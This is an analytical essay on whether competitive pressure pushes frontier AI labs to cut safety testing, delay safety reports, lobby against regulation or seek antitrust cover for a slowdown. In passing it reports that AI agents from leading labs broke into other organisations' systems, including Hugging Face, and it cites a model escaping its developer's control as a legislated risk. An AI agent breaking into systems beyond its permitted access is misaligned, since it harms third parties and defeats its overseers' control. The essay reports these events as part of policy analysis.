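Meta contrasts less sharply with OpenAI than it seemed to in August, when PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. This is his own account of the delay, and he implied in the same remarks that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

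Google and Meta make enormous profits from advertising, so they could afford to pause training more easily than OpenAI could. Yet neither is known to have announced a training pause like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, so money alone evidently doesn't make a lab cautious.

That doesn't show that Google and Meta are more reckless than OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic were reacting to agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, and Google and Meta may have had no incident as serious. A lab that is behind also has an added reason to keep going when the leaders stop, because it can catch up. Anyone attributing the difference to the people in charge would first need to rule out both explanations.

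### OpenAI's shrinking safety tests

The timing test is whether a lab's standards loosen when a rival moves. The best-documented case is OpenAI, whose safety tests became much shorter between 2023 and 2025.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of safety testing. In May 2024 it launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. Staff told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed the main safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date, and had sent out launch party invitations before anyone knew the results (*OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, 2024). "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

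A year later the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some testers had less than a week to test o3, a more capable model. Its sources blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the tests. OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

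OpenAI's reply has some merit. A computer can run a set of questions overnight that would take people weeks, and testers who have already examined several similar models know where to look. But automated tests mostly find the dangers that somebody thought to test for. If a problem appears only after two months of use, running more questions in the first week may not reveal it.

The launch of GPT-4o also shows why timing alone doesn't prove that competition forced a lab's choice. OpenAI may have chosen the date to draw attention away from Google's conference, which would be a form of competition. But it is hard to see how launching a week later could have ruined OpenAI. If the staff were right, the company gave up safety testing to protect a publicity advantage, and its leaders could have chosen not to.

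In 2026 OpenAI dropped a planned release after internal tests went badly, so bad test results can still stop a release there. The company hasn't said publicly how many weeks it now gives its testers.

### The "code red"

On November 18, 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" in a staff memo reported by The Information and the Wall Street Journal. He told staff to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and to put off work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped but that the model had been in development for many months.

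The episode leaves little doubt that a rival's release can change OpenAI's priorities within days. It is much weaker evidence that the company gave up safety, because the work Altman is known to have postponed was on other products, and OpenAI published a safety report with GPT-5.2.

The code red also showed that OpenAI had some slack. When its leaders thought ChatGPT was in trouble, they freed up staff by delaying less urgent work. A lab could presumably do the same for a safety problem, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026 when it moved product engineers to security work.

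### Do releases follow rivals' releases?

Nobody seems to have published systematic data on whether labs bring releases forward when a rival launches a model. Anecdotes are easy to find. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days after Google released Gemini 3. But leading labs release models so often that many launches will fall close together by chance.

Suppose a lab has four rivals, and each releases six models a year at random times. The average number of rival releases in any given week is $24 \times 7/365 \approx 0.46$. The chance that at least one rival released something in the week before the lab's own launch is then

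$$1 - e^{-0.46} \approx 37\%.$$

More than a third of the lab's launches would seem to respond to a rival's even if the lab ignored rivals' launch dates. To show that the lab was responding to rivals, a researcher would need to find a much higher share, and would preferably compare each launch date with the one in the lab's earlier plans.

The delays of 2026 fit the timing test better, though there were only a few. Each time, from Mythos in the spring to Anthropic's training delay in November, the lab that slowed down was doing well against its closest rival, judging by what Amodei and thezvi wrote about who was ahead.

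One would expect this pattern if competition makes labs less careful and a lead lets them be more careful. It would also appear if labs simply like to be generous when they give up little by it. Incidents are also a more obvious reason for OpenAI's pauses than an easing of pressure. Three or four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, but they do count against the cynical prediction that labs loosen their standards under pressure and never tighten them again.

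### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Once a lab has tested a model, publishing the results takes a few people some days of writing and need not delay the launch. Under the scope test, a late report is therefore a sign that the lab chose the delay, unless it hadn't finished the tests.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short safety document, known as a model card, about three weeks later. Google said the release was "experimental" and that it had already done safety tests. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise on openness it had made at the AI summit in Seoul.

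xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on August 20, six weeks after the launch. If both companies had really run their tests before launch, as they said, competition hardly explains why they kept the results back. A determinist could suggest that they feared giving rivals useful information, but other labs published such results on launch day.

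DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 with a detailed technical paper but no results from safety tests. This case is harder to judge because it is unclear whether DeepSeek ran any. Publishing results it already had would have taken little effort, but running the tests takes staff and computing power that a smaller company may lack.

In November 2025, Google and xAI published model cards at launch for their next major models, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the most powerful models to publish a report by the time they release such a model. Publishing on time is now much weaker evidence of a lab's own priorities, but the change to on-time publication shows that it was feasible.

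The labs' safety frameworks still differ in content. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. It says that xAI's evaluations have "gaping holes", with no data on whether its models can do AI research, and that xAI doesn't tie breaches of its danger thresholds to release decisions. DeepSeek still hadn't published a safety framework in June 2026. According to *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, a Croatian article from Bug, the institute acknowledged in an earlier edition of its index that strict Chinese rules on AI may lead companies there to do less of the self-regulation that Western reviewers reward.

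### Staff who want to raise an alarm

Protecting whistleblowers also takes little effort and doesn't slow down training runs. A lab has to write a policy, give staff somewhere to take a concern, and not punish them for raising it.

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after journalists revealed them. By the time an earlier edition of the index came out, it was the only rated company with a published whistleblowing policy, according to Bug. Meta's written policy now gets reasonable marks, but the Future of Life Institute says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute urges DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, to establish and publish a policy.

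Labs have one competitive reason to be wary of whistleblowers, which is that a rival could learn secrets from a leak. But a policy can limit disclosures to safety problems and direct them to a regulator or a board member. Meta, for example, would therefore find it difficult to argue that competition from Google forces it to silence its critics.

Some precautions would reduce the power of a lab's leaders more than they would hurt the lab's competitive position. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also says it remains unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the chief executive's agreement. Giving a safety group the final word might occasionally delay a model, which is a real drawback, but most of the time it would only limit the leaders' freedom to decide for themselves. Competition doesn't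 explain why they would want to keep that freedom.

### How much a lab's position could explain

The determinist's best reply to these comparisons is that no two labs are under the same pressure, because they differ in their lead, funding and customers. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which may value reliability. Google can spend the profits from its search engine. Mistral is small and sells open models. On this view, differences in behaviour reflect differences in circumstances, and the variation test can never be run on labs under equal pressure, as it requires.

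The index puts a rough limit on how much this reply can explain. American labs' scores range from 2.66 (Anthropic) to 0.65 (xAI), a spread of 2.01 points. The three highest-scoring labs are also leaders in capability, and the lowest score among them is Google's 2.01. If the advantages of being ahead accounted for the whole gap between Google and xAI, position would explain 1.36 points, or about two thirds of the spread.

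This estimate is generous because the gap between leaders and followers includes xAI's failure to answer the survey, which had little to do with its place in the race. The gap also includes whatever made the leading labs different from the start, such as founders who worried about safety and hired people who agreed with them. The experts can't separate these influences, and nine companies are too few to separate them statistically.

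Funding doesn't explain the remaining third well. Google has by far the most secure funding of the three leaders but the lowest score. Some of that third may just be disagreement between the judges.

Meta and xAI resemble each other more than either resembles Anthropic. Both are American, trail the leaders, and have a rich parent company or owner. Yet Meta passed and xAI failed, seven months after xAI had ranked above Meta. Their customers differ, and Meta had more to lose from bad publicity, but it is hard to find a change in competition between December and June that would explain why one company rose and the other fell.

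The reply works best for burdensome precautions. A lab with a three-month lead can test for another six weeks at less risk than a lab with no lead, and the delays of 2026 suggest that labs behave accordingly. The reply works poorly for publishing a finished safety report, answering a questionnaire or leaving critics alone, because these put little burden on a lab, whether it is ahead or behind.

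## Whether labs seek rules that would bind their rivals too

If a lab can't slow down because its rivals won't, the obvious remedy is a law that slows all of them. Whether labs seek or resist such laws is therefore a test of whether competition forces them into unsafe practices.

Waiting six weeks alone would have cost Larch, the hypothetical lab, 8% of next year's revenue, and its leaders would not give up more than 3% for a safety measure. Suppose most of the 8% came from customers switching to the rival. If a law made both labs wait, Larch might lose only 2%, which is within its leaders' limit. Leaders who rushed because of the rival should welcome that law, and if they lobby against it, they probably had other reasons to rush.

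Opposing the law doesn't always count against a lab, though. If the law couldn't bind a Chinese competitor, and Larch's loss rose to 5% because customers left for that competitor, Larch could oppose the law without contradicting itself. It could also object that the required tests were useless, or that an official could use the law to punish a company he disliked.

A lab's support for a law can also be misleading. If a law costs Larch 2% of its revenue and a small competitor 20%, Larch has a selfish reason to back it. Many AI laws also wouldn't slow any lab down. A lab that must publish its safety plans can still train and release models as fast as it likes, so its support for a disclosure law is weak evidence that it wants to leave the race.

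### California's first attempt

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required more than disclosure from developers of models that cost over $100 million to train. They would have had to hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the bill would have barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. The bill would also have bound OpenAI's main American rivals, so by opposing it OpenAI turned down some relief from competitive pressure. Preferring a national law is a respectable reason to oppose a state bill, but in March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a voluntary partnership that would also exempt AI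 companies from state laws.

Anthropic first asked California to weaken the bill, partly by limiting the state's power to act before harm had occurred. After lawmakers made many of the changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though the company wasn't certain. Elon Musk, whose lab was then behind the leaders, said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

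### Support for disclosure laws

States then turned to milder laws. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He said the company had focused on transparency because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so stricter rules might have missed the real dangers.

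This is Anthropic's own account, but the company did endorse SB 53 before the legislature's final vote. The company had to change little to comply, because it already published most of what the law requires.

OpenAI's claim to have backed the same laws is weaker. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company "has supported" all three. But in August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, he asked Governor Newsom to treat labs as compliant with state rules if they had joined certain federal or European arrangements.

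Lehane also says OpenAI has supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. That same week, Axios reported that Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, had pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts. Both accounts could be true if the company changed its position.

In his September article, Lehane called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills. He said OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. The legislature had already passed all four, and the governor had yet to act on them. Two dealt with AI auditors and assessors, one with chatbots for children, and one with companies that make synthetic genes. As he describes them, none limits how fast a lab may train or release a frontier model.

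He also wanted governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, which would be a remedy for a race. He said OpenAI expected to support a serious bill in Congress, but he didn't name one.

### Political money

In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million. It favours one light set of national rules over separate state laws, and its first target was Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but it is still awkward for OpenAI to claim credit for supporting the act when its president was paying for a campaign against Bores.

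Meta set up its own committees to support state politicians friendly to the industry. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is better evidence than an endorsement that Anthropic wants binding rules, because it helped to elect people who might regulate the company.

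Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). A leaked document showed what the lobbyists asked for, which the spending total does not.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In his June essay, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft. He wanted outside testing to be mandatory and the government to have the power to block models that failed. In October, Politico revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

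Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to halt the model.

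The figures match those in California's laws, but SB 53 uses them to define which risks a lab must assess and report. Waiting until a catastrophe is imminent makes much less sense for stopping a model than for reporting on it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the government would still have had to show a court that something far worse was about to happen.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank, expected evaluators to compete by offering labs the least bothersome audits at the lowest price, much as New York's garages competed to pass dirty cars. Hashim also points out that the draft would never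 let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model.

Anthropic had some reason to want limits on the government's power. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Pentagon had punished it for refusing two military uses, and in June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes comments from Bullock, who said that the powers Anthropic's draft bill left out were the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. Bullock called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other labs had offered.

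But distrust of the president doesn't explain why the draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including parts of some that Anthropic had helped to pass. A company that feared the White House might be expected to leave California's powers alone. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so overriding state laws fit that position only if the draft counted as strong. Within days of the leak, the company promised to rewrite the part that overrode them.

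### The five principles

On November 30, Amodei proposed something stricter. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) lists all five of his principles for a federal law:

1. Labs must assess a new frontier model's risks before they train it, use it internally or release it, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test and audit frontier models.
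3. Independent evaluators must have roughly the same access as employees.
4. Labs must wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The authorities can stop a lab from training or deploying a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities.

These differ from the October draft on most of the points that critics had attacked:

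| | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| Grounds | An imminent catastrophe from one of three causes | Unacceptable risk to the public, or safeguards that don't match the model's abilities |
| Who evaluates models | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license |
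| State laws | The bill overrides several kinds | States may go further in most areas |

The fourth principle comes closer than anything else in these proposals to a rule that slows every lab by a stated amount. By the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's own 14-day wait, a lab would lose about 10 to 15 days of progress if the new model made its research 20% faster, and 30 to 45 days if the model doubled its speed.

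The labs whose models help most with research would therefore lose the most from the wait. Anthropic is one of them, since Tech Trenches notes that, by the company's own index, Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development. The proposal counts in Anthropic's favour because the limit would hurt it more than its weaker competitors.

Amodei also addressed the strongest objection to a national law, which is that it wouldn't bind Chinese labs. According to Mowshowitz, he argued that the United States had a large enough advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it had other ways to slow China down. If he is right, the objection isn't a good reason to reject his proposals.

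Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that between the October draft and the November essay, critics attacked the draft and Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January. Anthropic may have listened to its critics or concluded that a stronger law was coming anyway. Tech Trenches trusts the private draft more than the public essay. The draft does show what Anthropic was willing to settle for under a Republican Congress, while the waiting period has no bill text or sponsor yet. Whether Anthropic's lobbyists now press for the waiting period will be better evidence of the company's intentions than the essay is.

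### Statements that bind nobody

In July 2026 employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and more than 1,200 had soon signed it. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes their request that the American government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. His endorsement is useful, but supporting the development of tools for a slowdown commits a company to very little.

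On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A lab that breaks it faces embarrassment at most, so its rivals don't get the assurance that a law would give them.

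In a statement on November 30, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each increase. It argued that shared standards were essential so that progress could continue without putting careful labs "at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. A lab that competition was pushing into unsafe practices should want such standards. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

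OpenAI did suggest how to measure progress, and it favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely next words, so lower is better. The score depends on which text a lab uses and how the model divides it up, so comparing labs would require a common test that none of them had trained on.

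OpenAI has begun publishing its own scores even though they are commercially sensitive. It complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to sustain when firms find out quickly what their rivals are doing. Publishing the scores therefore helps a little, provided other labs do the same.

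### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Labs could try to agree among themselves to slow down without going through Congress, but US antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to produce less.

Good motives may not protect an agreement between labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. The court held that they couldn't defend the ban by assuming that competition itself was unreasonable, which is close to what the labs assume about the AI race.

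Lawyers disagree about how antitrust law applies to AI. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the labs should have described their plans as writing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law protects an agreement to prevent a catastrophe because it increases output and promotes competition.

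Competitors can also break the law by agreeing to be less careful. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they agreed not to clean their cars' exhaust better than the rules required.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection and that labs may need new legislation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law permits.

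In September 2026, Amodei requested an antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss joint limits on their pace, as Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman replied that labs needn't wait for an exemption before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. AI companies have nevertheless approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

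Agreeing to slow down carries a real legal danger. Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) over an alleged agreement to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, says their lawyers built the complaint from the companies' public statements. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the lawyers also cited the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

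Fear of competition law is a believable reason for not agreeing to a joint pause, but it is a bad reason for not seeking a binding rule, because American courts generally protect companies that lobby the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition between them. A lab worried about the legal risk of a private agreement has more reason to support a public rule.

### Too convenient or too weak

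Some critics think the labs want rules that would protect them from competitors. David Sacks called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel, according to Clubic. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic can bear government tests, resident evaluators and a long wait, but a lab trying to catch up cannot.

The cost could indeed be a heavier burden for smaller companies. A newcomer with $1 billion in revenue would spend a fifth of it on evaluators if it had to pay the $200 million a year that Anthropic is paying Accenture. But Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, and Lehane wants to exempt start-ups and small developers. Since a single training run at the frontier may soon cost $1 billion, the cost of evaluators is unlikely to be what keeps most newcomers out.

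Others think the proposals would achieve too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years of slowdown, so the United States should pause AI research and then try very hard to reach an agreement with China. The estimate comes from his own group's model and is very uncertain. But in the same model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which suggests the proposed law would do much more than Anthropic has done alone.

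The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, has suggested stronger national rules. One would require labs to use at least 70% of their computing power for serving customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Another would bar them from using models less than nine months old for AI research. Limits like these would be harder to evade than a rule that depends on judging whether a model is safe.

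Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. But even if Lifland is right, a lab can pass the remedy test by seeking a rule too weak to make AI safe, as long as the rule would restrain rivals enough to relieve the pressure the lab complains about.

Both groups of critics could be right about a law that required expensive audits but almost never let anyone stop a model, since it would burden newcomers without slowing the leaders. Anthropic's October draft came closer to such a law than its November principles do.

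### Which labs pass

Since 2025, Anthropic has supported disclosure laws that would also bind its rivals. It has publicly supported giving the government power to block models since June 2026, though its own draft would have made that power very hard to use. It first proposed a legal limit on the pace of AI research on November 30, and has not yet shown that it will lobby for one.

Musk's support for SB 1047 is evidence that xAI wanted rules that would bind its rivals too in 2024, although xAI was behind and would also have benefited from slowing the leaders. Google opposed the bill. Google DeepMind's Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but that is weaker evidence than Google's support for a particular law would be.

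The test applies less well to Meta, which complains less than other labs that competition forces it to take risks. Mark Zuckerberg responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that labs already have a strong incentive to fix their models, since customers won't buy a dangerous product. Someone who believes that can consistently oppose new rules, but he can't also blame competition when his own company neglects safety.

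OpenAI has supported audit and disclosure rules that would bind its rivals too since September 2026, if its lobbyists now support what Lehane endorsed. It has backed limits on the pace of AI in principle but has not proposed a specific rule. Its earlier record is much worse. A month before it added its clause about careless rivals to its safety framework, it asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws, some of which could have required those rivals to be more careful.
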